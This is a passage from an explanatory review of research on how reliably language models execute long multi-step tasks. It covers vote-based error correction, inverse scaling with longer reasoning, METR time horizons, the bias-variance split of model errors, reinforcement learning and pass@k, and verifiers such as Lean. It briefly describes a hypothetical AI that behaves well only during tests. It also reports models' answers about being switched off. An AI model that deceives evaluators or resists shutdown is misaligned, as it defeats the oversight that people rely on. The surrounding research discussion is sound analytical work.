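In another experiment, the models received many words at once and had to return a single total. The researchers looked for the most words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. Reasoning models did far better. The last column below shows the constant step accuracy that would give the same result according to the formula.

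| Model | Steps completed | Equivalent step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 completed five times as many steps as Claude 4 Sonnet, although their equivalent step accuracies differ by only about 0.04 percentage points. Both models are from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the limits of current models.

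The task is also unusually simple. A model can add up parts of a long list separately and combine the results, so the steps don't depend on each other as strictly as they do in tracking the five cups. Sinha and colleagues consider success on this task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real work offers many possible actions and often more than one good plan.

### Voting on every step

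A system can also complete longer chains without a more accurate model by correcting errors as it goes. Ordinary computers do this. Bits occasionally flip in memory or during transmission, and error-correcting codes repair them, so programmers can treat the machine as exact.

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system splits a task into single steps and runs a model repeatedly on each step until one answer leads every other by k votes.

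To see how much this helps, suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise. This is the worst case, because different mistakes would split the wrong votes. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it must contain w + k correct ones, so its probability is

pʷ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)ʷ

Now swap every vote in that sequence, so that the wrong answer wins by k instead. The probability becomes

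(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ × pʷ

The original sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has a losing partner like this, so the same ratio holds for the total probabilities of winning and losing. The chance that the system accepts the wrong answer is therefore

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

When the step accuracy p is 99%, p / (1 − p) is 99, so raising the required lead by one vote makes an error about 99 times less likely. The table shows the effect on a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

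| Required lead | Error per step if p = 99% | Chance of a perfect run | Error per step if p = 99.9% | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0 | 1 in 1,000 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0 | 1 in 998,002 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 1 in 996 billion | almost 100% |

The vote lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total computation grows slightly faster than the number of steps, since each step needs a few more votes in a longer chain.

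The task has to be split into small pieces. If a single request covered 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy per step, only about one response in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would almost never find enough matching answers. This may be one reason majority voting on the final total improved performance only slightly in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. Each request contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next request. The system accepted each answer only once it led by three votes, and it completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

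The researchers also discarded any response that had the wrong format or was longer than about 750 tokens. Responses under 700 tokens were wrong about once in 1,000 times, while longer ones were wrong about 10% of the time. Long responses were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they often came from the same few difficult steps, so removing them made it less likely that several votes for a step would all be wrong.

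The method requires somebody to define the steps and supply the strategy in advance, so the experiment tested execution and not planning. The software must also be able to tell when two answers are the same. Finally, the correct answer must be more likely than any particular wrong one at every step, not just on average. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some step and always makes the same mistake otherwise, a required lead of three lowers its chance of getting that step right from 40% to about 23%. This is a realistic concern, because GPT-5.2 got some Checker Jumping moves wrong more than half the time in Pushkin and Abbé's tests.

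In the Tower of Hanoi, the errors were mostly unrelated. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times. One move in the full run still took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. The researchers also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers by having models split up the task themselves, but the million-step result does not depend on that ability.

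### When more reasoning makes answers worse

A reasoning model can use extra text to check its work, so a longer chain of thought often improves accuracy. But *s1* (2025) measured accuracy against the number of tokens a model used for thinking and found that the gains eventually flattened out.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% when it reasoned at length. In its chains of thought, it sometimes considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

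Familiar wording caused a similar problem. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the task was to count the rooms. Models tried to apply the solution to the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, although the correct answer was one.

In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, but the longer Claude Opus 4 reasoned, the more its predictions depended on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

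Longer answers could be less accurate even if the extra reasoning helps, because models tend to write more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong. Gema and colleagues' study partly rules out this explanation. In one version of the experiment, they compared answers to the same question by generating five responses to each question and ranking them by length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek's R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest.

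But even on the same question, a model may go wrong early in one attempt and write more as a result. The error would then cause the extra length, rather than the reverse. The long responses that Meyerson and colleagues discarded could be examples of this.

Telling the model how long to reason is a more informative test. When Gema and colleagues did this, Claude Opus 4 still got worse at counting fruit, which suggests that extra reasoning can cause errors. R1 did not show the same large fall. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy fell in the longest responses when models chose their own length, but results were mixed when the prompt set a reasoning budget. The test is imperfect because telling a model to "think harder" may also suggest that the question is complicated.

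The harm also seems limited to certain kinds of task. Accuracy stayed high with extended reasoning on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests, and Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to find failures.

### Time horizons for practical tasks

Researchers can count the steps in a sum or a puzzle, but it is unclear what counts as one step in debugging a program. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually spends much less than two hours on a task of that length.

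METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve relating the model's probability of success to the time professionals need. A task has to be a connected piece of work, so solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

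GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long they would take people. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

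Measured horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. On the new set, horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* reports only 14 tasks in the range of lengths it treats as most relevant, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

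The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

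Another problem with the 80% horizon is that its calculated value can fall when a model gets better at very long tasks that it rarely completes. METR (2026) notes that both horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters, so results on very long tasks also affect the 80% horizon.

Time horizons can also measure what models do without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, another forum post, estimates that the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer immediately. The model also did much better than earlier ones on tasks that require sequential steps. Sinha and colleagues' limit of six steps therefore probably no longer describes the best models, although the two tests used different tasks.

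### Does success fall as the formula predicts?

In METR's tests, GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length, whereas under the formula they would all have a similar chance of success. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with an even chance on every attempt would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. Much of GPT-5's failure rate came from particular tasks it could not do, rather than from occasional slips that could happen on any task.

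Data from inside OpenAI allow a similar check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the chance of error per hour were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. The October figure would have fallen from 46% to about 21%, but it fell only to 35%. The March figures also fell less than predicted. The agents may have corrected some errors, or the tasks may have varied so much in difficulty that length mattered less. OpenAI's success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models.

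These rates are much lower than a 12-hour horizon would suggest, since agents still failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is a useful check on those forecasts, but it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that software can score.

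In November 2026, METR published new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has a fixed list of steps, so carrying out steps more accurately may not be enough to improve these results.

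## Do larger models fail less, and do they fail differently?

Larger language models usually make fewer mistakes than smaller models from the same family and can carry out more steps before going wrong. The mistakes they still make may also be of a different kind. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has probably learned something false or is using the wrong method, while one whose answer changes between attempts may be able to find the right answer, but not reliably.

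### Bias and variance

Statisticians call these two kinds of error bias and variance. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its individual answers spread around that average.

Suppose a question has four options and the correct answer is A. We can write the answer A as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The error of an answer is its squared distance from (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0 for A and 2 for any other option. Over many attempts, the average error splits exactly into two parts:

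average error = (bias)² + variance

If a model wrongly answers B all ten times, its average answer is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared bias is 2 and the variance is 0.

Suppose another model answers A four times and B, C and D twice each. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so the squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The squared distance from this average is 0.48 for each answer of A and 0.88 for each of the others, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.72.

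Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. The table adds a third model, which is right nine times out of ten:

| Ten answers | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 A, 2 B, 2 C, 2 D | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

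The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence, because almost all of its small error comes from variance. Critics of the study objected that a ratio like this can rise while a model improves in every way, and that the word "incoherence" suggests muddled thinking. The researchers agreed that their wording was confusing and revised their summary to stress that the measure describes what a model's errors are like, not how often they occur.

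### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, ran their experiments in the summer of 2025. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included:

- Multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU
- SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix reported faults in real software
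- Questions about the model's own attitudes to matters such as being switched off

They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each set, so some of the variance comes from changes in the prompt rather than from random token choice. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of the software's tests each attempt passed. Their main multiple-choice results use a version of the measure based on logarithms of probabilities, but the squared distances in the table gave similar patterns.

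The researchers sorted the questions by how much the models wrote before answering. In every setting where they could measure it, error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger models were more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected, which the researchers chose as an example because it had some of the highest variance in the set.

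The difficulty of the questions could explain the pattern, as it could in Gema and colleagues' tests of long reasoning. One critic called the result obvious, arguing that harder questions lead to more random mistakes. But hard questions can also produce consistent ones, for example when a familiar method gives the wrong answer.

To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with more reasoning. The same happened on SWE-bench when they compared attempts with more and fewer actions.

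Another critic pointed out that this could be a property of the questions. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two of the four options look plausible, while a long one can lead to any of them. Longer answers would then vary more regardless of which model wrote them.

When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning correlates strongly with inconsistent mistakes, but this result suggests that allowing a model more reasoning does not make its mistakes less consistent.

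### Easy and hard questions

To study the effect of size, the researchers compared Qwen3 models on MMLU. They grouped the questions by the length of the 32-billion-weight model's reasoning, which they used as a rough measure of difficulty.

Accuracy improved with size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the error there even as the total error shrank. The pattern on GPQA was similar. Two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, mostly followed it too, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

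The paper's summary emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". A critic replied that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell in most comparisons between models of different sizes. One of the researchers answered that it rose clearly with model size in two of their three kinds of experiment, and that results were mixed in the third. But only the third kind tested existing language models of different sizes.

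One of the other two was a survey of 15 people. Some listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models, others ranked the list by intelligence, and a third group ranked it by coherence, meaning how consistently each one pursues a single set of goals. Those judged more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey recorded opinions, and a large company may seem less coherent than a small one just because it does more things.

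### Learning to walk downhill

In the remaining experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, from scratch to imitate an optimiser. An optimiser is a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The function here was shaped like a long, narrow valley in four dimensions. At each step, a transformer received its current position as a string of digits and had to write the next step in the same form.

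The researchers then let each network take 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. The error would be bias if all the paths ended at the same wrong place, and variance if they ended scattered around the lowest point. Both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster, so the networks improved more at learning where to go than at getting there reliably.

The variance in this experiment comes from different starting points, each of which led to its own sequence of small mistakes. It does not come from random token choice, because the networks always picked the most probable token. This shows that a completely repeatable system can still be inconsistent in its errors.

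A critic argued that the small networks' bias reflects a lack of ability and is not evidence about whether they would pursue a different goal. This limits what the experiment can show about AI systems with goals of their own. The experiment is better evidence about how reliably networks carry out a task, since networks with the right target still drifted away from it over many steps.

### Averaging several answers

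If the answers to a question are independent, averaging E of them divides the variance by E, because their random deviations partly cancel out. The bias does not change. For the model that answered A four times out of ten, the effect would be:

| Answers averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

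The average still gives A a weight of only about 40%, which is why the bias remains. But A has more weight than any other option, so a system that chose the option with the highest average would usually be right. Averaging makes no difference for the model that always answers B.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. As expected, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed about the same.

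Averaging over several attempts is harder when a model takes actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email. The system that completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi avoided this problem because it could sample each move several times before making it.

### From test errors to future failures

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures on complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This part of the study attracted the most criticism.

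Even when variance is high relative to bias, the remaining bias can still be harmful. The ratio also pools failures with different causes. One critic distinguishes an AI agent that loses track of an instruction it read much earlier, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that has the information but weighs it badly. All three can add to the same variance. The critic suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision, or prompting the agent to ask for more information, to see which failures disappear. These changes might fix the first two problems, but the third would need different training.

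Critics also objected to predicting the behaviour of far more capable systems from multiple-choice questions and tiny networks. A system that deliberately behaved well during tests would show no bias in them, whatever it did later. AI companies are also working hard to make models pursue long tasks reliably, so the current inconsistency may not last.

One of the researchers replied that companies are trying to reduce total error, not to change how it divides into bias and variance. He also argued that trends measured in small systems have often continued in much larger ones, and said he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. This is a reasonable case for studying the split, but the measured trend with model size is mixed, so it doesn't clearly predict how future systems will fail. The trend with reasoning length is much stronger, but both trends come from tasks with known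 answers. Calculating bias requires a correct answer, so the measure is hard to apply to open-ended goals.

### What training adds to size

Developers rarely change only a model's size. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose faster with size for models in reasoning mode than for versions without it. Hägele and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning multiplies the benefit of size. But the versions without reasoning had to answer immediately, so the comparison also includes the benefit of writing a chain of thought.

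A more basic question is whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers investigate this by giving the model many attempts. Pass@k is the proportion of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

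pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model takes a hypothetical test with two problems. Before reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Afterwards, it solves the first problem 80% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

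The trained model does much better with only one attempt, but the original model can solve more of the test with a hundred.

Researchers don't know p exactly, so they estimate pass@k by making a larger number of attempts, n, and counting the correct ones, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct answer. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%.

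### More reliable on fewer problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with the same models after reinforcement learning. They tested them on mathematics, coding and problems with images. In almost every comparison, the trained model did better with one attempt per problem, but the base model overtook it once both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

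In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and tested it on new problems of the same kind:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

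Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to problems it rarely got right. On AIME, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in coding, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing.

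They then measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about as high as for the more typical of the base model's own solutions, which suggests that training had not introduced an unfamiliar way of reasoning. But this check covered only two problems.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but does not extend what they can solve. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, in which it learns from solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

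### Why rare solutions disappear

The way these models learn helps to explain the pattern. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common way to score a group of attempts at the same problem, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training signal for attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

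where rᵢ is its score. If two of eight attempts succeed, the signal is about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure, so training makes the successful solutions more probable. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, and the signal is zero. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces eight failures in a row about 92% of the time, so the model usually learns nothing from it.

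Training on other problems continues to change the weights. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses fall mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves. Training can settle on a common wrong approach before the model produces the rare correct one.

### Does the decline mean that nothing new was learned?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 often falls but dispute what Yue and colleagues infer from it. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, a reasonable estimate of its success rate is 1/8, which makes success within 256 attempts almost certain. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems. Most training is on problems like this. In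 their experiment, continuing from the 5th to the 20th pass through the training problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

A fall in the total could therefore hide some gains. Chen and colleagues followed individual problems and found that, early in training, the model became able to solve some that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. In their account, a failed attempt scores −1, so training can still push a model away from approaches that fail unless the software subtracts the group's average. This may explain the apparent conflict with the zero signal that Cai and colleagues describe.

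These results weaken the claim that reinforcement learning can never extend what a model solves, but they do not prove that the newly solved problems were out of reach before. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so training may only have raised the success rate on some of these problems from a very low level. Since softmax gives every token some probability, no solution is impossible for a base model, and the boundary between solvable and unsolvable problems depends on how many attempts researchers allow.

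Cai and colleagues tried to move that boundary. They used 256 attempts per problem to find problems that a model solved rarely or never, gave it a few worked solutions from a teacher model, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models' across five models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions weaken this result as a challenge to Yue and colleagues, who had already found that learning from a stronger model extends what a model can solve.

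*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Reinforcement learning may only make a model more accurate at individual steps it already knows, which lets it complete much longer chains. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete it about once in 70,000 attempts, so its pass@256 would be about 0.4%. With 95% accuracy per step, it would succeed in 7.7% of attempts, and its pass@256 would be almost 100%. The model could then solve a problem that had been practically impossible for it, without having learned any new kind of step.

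Research on combining skills gives some support for this. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning seems to have taught models to combine skills from their earlier training, though it is unclear whether they can learn completely new ones. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its ability.

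Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights and far less training than a leading commercial model receives. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model. OpenAI's proof about the unit distance problem doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show how often the same model would have found the solution before reinforcement learning.

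Reinforcement learning could also change the balance between bias and variance, making a model's mistakes more consistent on some questions and less consistent on others. A base model might answer a question correctly once in ten attempts and give the same wrong answer the other nine times, for an error-incoherence of 0.1. If training removes the rare correct answer, error-incoherence falls to 0, and averaging more answers can no longer reveal that they ever varied. On a question that training teaches the model to answer correctly nine times out of ten, error-incoherence would rise to 0.9.

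## What changes when an exact checker is added?

If a model solves a problem only once in 256 attempts, the correct solution is of little use to someone who can't tell it from the 255 wrong ones. A verifier, a program that checks a proposed answer or proof by fixed rules, can identify the correct one.

### Proposing and checking

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Solving a satisfiability problem with 100 variables and 427 clauses may take a long search, but a program can check a proposed assignment by reading through the clauses once.

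If a verifier accepts every correct solution and rejects every incorrect one, the user gets a correct answer whenever at least one attempt is correct. The chance of this is pass@k, which equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
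| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike voting, an exact checker can identify a correct answer that comes up once in 1,000 attempts, even if a wrong answer is far more common.

However, the verifier has to be very accurate. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

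p / (p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are correct and a verifier accepts all of them. If it also accepts 1% of the wrong answers, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts only 0.1% of the wrong answers, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. Programmers' tests are imperfect verifiers of this kind, because a program can pass every test and still fail on some other input.

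Checking each step separately can help even more. A model with a step accuracy of 80% completes a 50-step chain correctly about once in 70,000 attempts. If a checker caught every wrong step immediately, the model would need about 63 proposed steps on average to finish the chain (50 ÷ 0.8). Proof checkers help less than this because they reject steps that break the rules but accept valid steps that don't bring the proof closer to completion.

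### AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe, combines Lean with a neural network:

1. The system starts with a problem written in Lean, which displays what is known and what remains to be proved.
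2. The network suggests possible next steps.
3. Lean tries each one. It either reports an error or shows what remains to be proved after that step.
4. The system searches through the resulting tree of possibilities, guided by the network, until nothing remains to be proved.
5. During training, reinforcement learning makes the network more likely to suggest steps that lead to complete proofs.

There were too few problems in Lean to train on, so Hubert and colleagues used a language model to turn about 1 million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations do little harm at this stage, because a statement that doesn't match the original problem can still be useful practice.

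At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. According to Google DeepMind (2024), this was the first time an AI system had reached silver-medal standard.

### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati describes what language models do as "approximate retrieval", but he also thinks they can be useful for planning if something else checks the plans. In 2024, he and his colleagues proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model writes a complete plan and programs called critics each check one aspect of it. For example, if a plan says to pick up a block with another block on top of it, a critic reports that the step is impossible. The software adds all the error reports to the prompt, and the model writes another plan. This repeats until every critic responsible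 for correctness accepts the plan or the model runs out of attempts.

AlphaProof checks each step as it searches, while LLM-Modulo checks a whole plan and returns comments to the model. Because these checks influence later attempts, the attempts are not independent, and the formula for n attempts is only a rough guide.

With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the critics, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, compared with about a third on a single attempt. It solved 70% in a domain about delivering packages, but only about 10% in a version of Blocks World that replaced the action names with unrelated words. The critics worked as before because the logic was the same, but GPT-4 rarely proposed a plan that passed their checks.

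The same group also tested GPT-4 on checking its own answers. Its performance fell sharply with self-checking but improved with an exact external checker. Most of that improvement came from asking again after each rejection, without explaining the error. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models plan or check their own work.

### The Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

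A year after AlphaProof's result, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Translated by people into a formal language | In ordinary language |
| Proofs | Formal | In ordinary language |
| Who or what checked the proofs | Software | People |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
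| Standard | Silver | Gold |

Former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the competition's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's. According to a post in the Lean community archive (2025), OpenAI's model did not use Lean or any other tool and had about as much time as the students. In 2024, the systems took up to three days on some problems.

The underlying models had also improved since 2024, but the 2025 results show that a network can write long, valid proofs for new problems without an exact checker.

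The systems may still have checked their own work. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* explains that such models often write several solutions, grade them and submit the best. This separates generating from checking in the same way, but the checker is a fallible network. The article also quotes the Olympiad's president, who said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods or whether the results were reproducible. In a parallel test of models already on the market, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, none produced a completely correct solution.

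Without a verifier, people also had to read the proofs to find out which were correct. This is practical for six school-level problems with known solutions. For research problems, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include several proofs or consequences of the same result. Most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces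 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

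Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but others may also be wrong because mathematicians have examined only some of the remaining 719. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

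A correct proof also isn't necessarily interesting or readable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he saw did better at citing other people's work.

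Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but only a record of the failures would show how often the model finds one.

### A correct proof of something else

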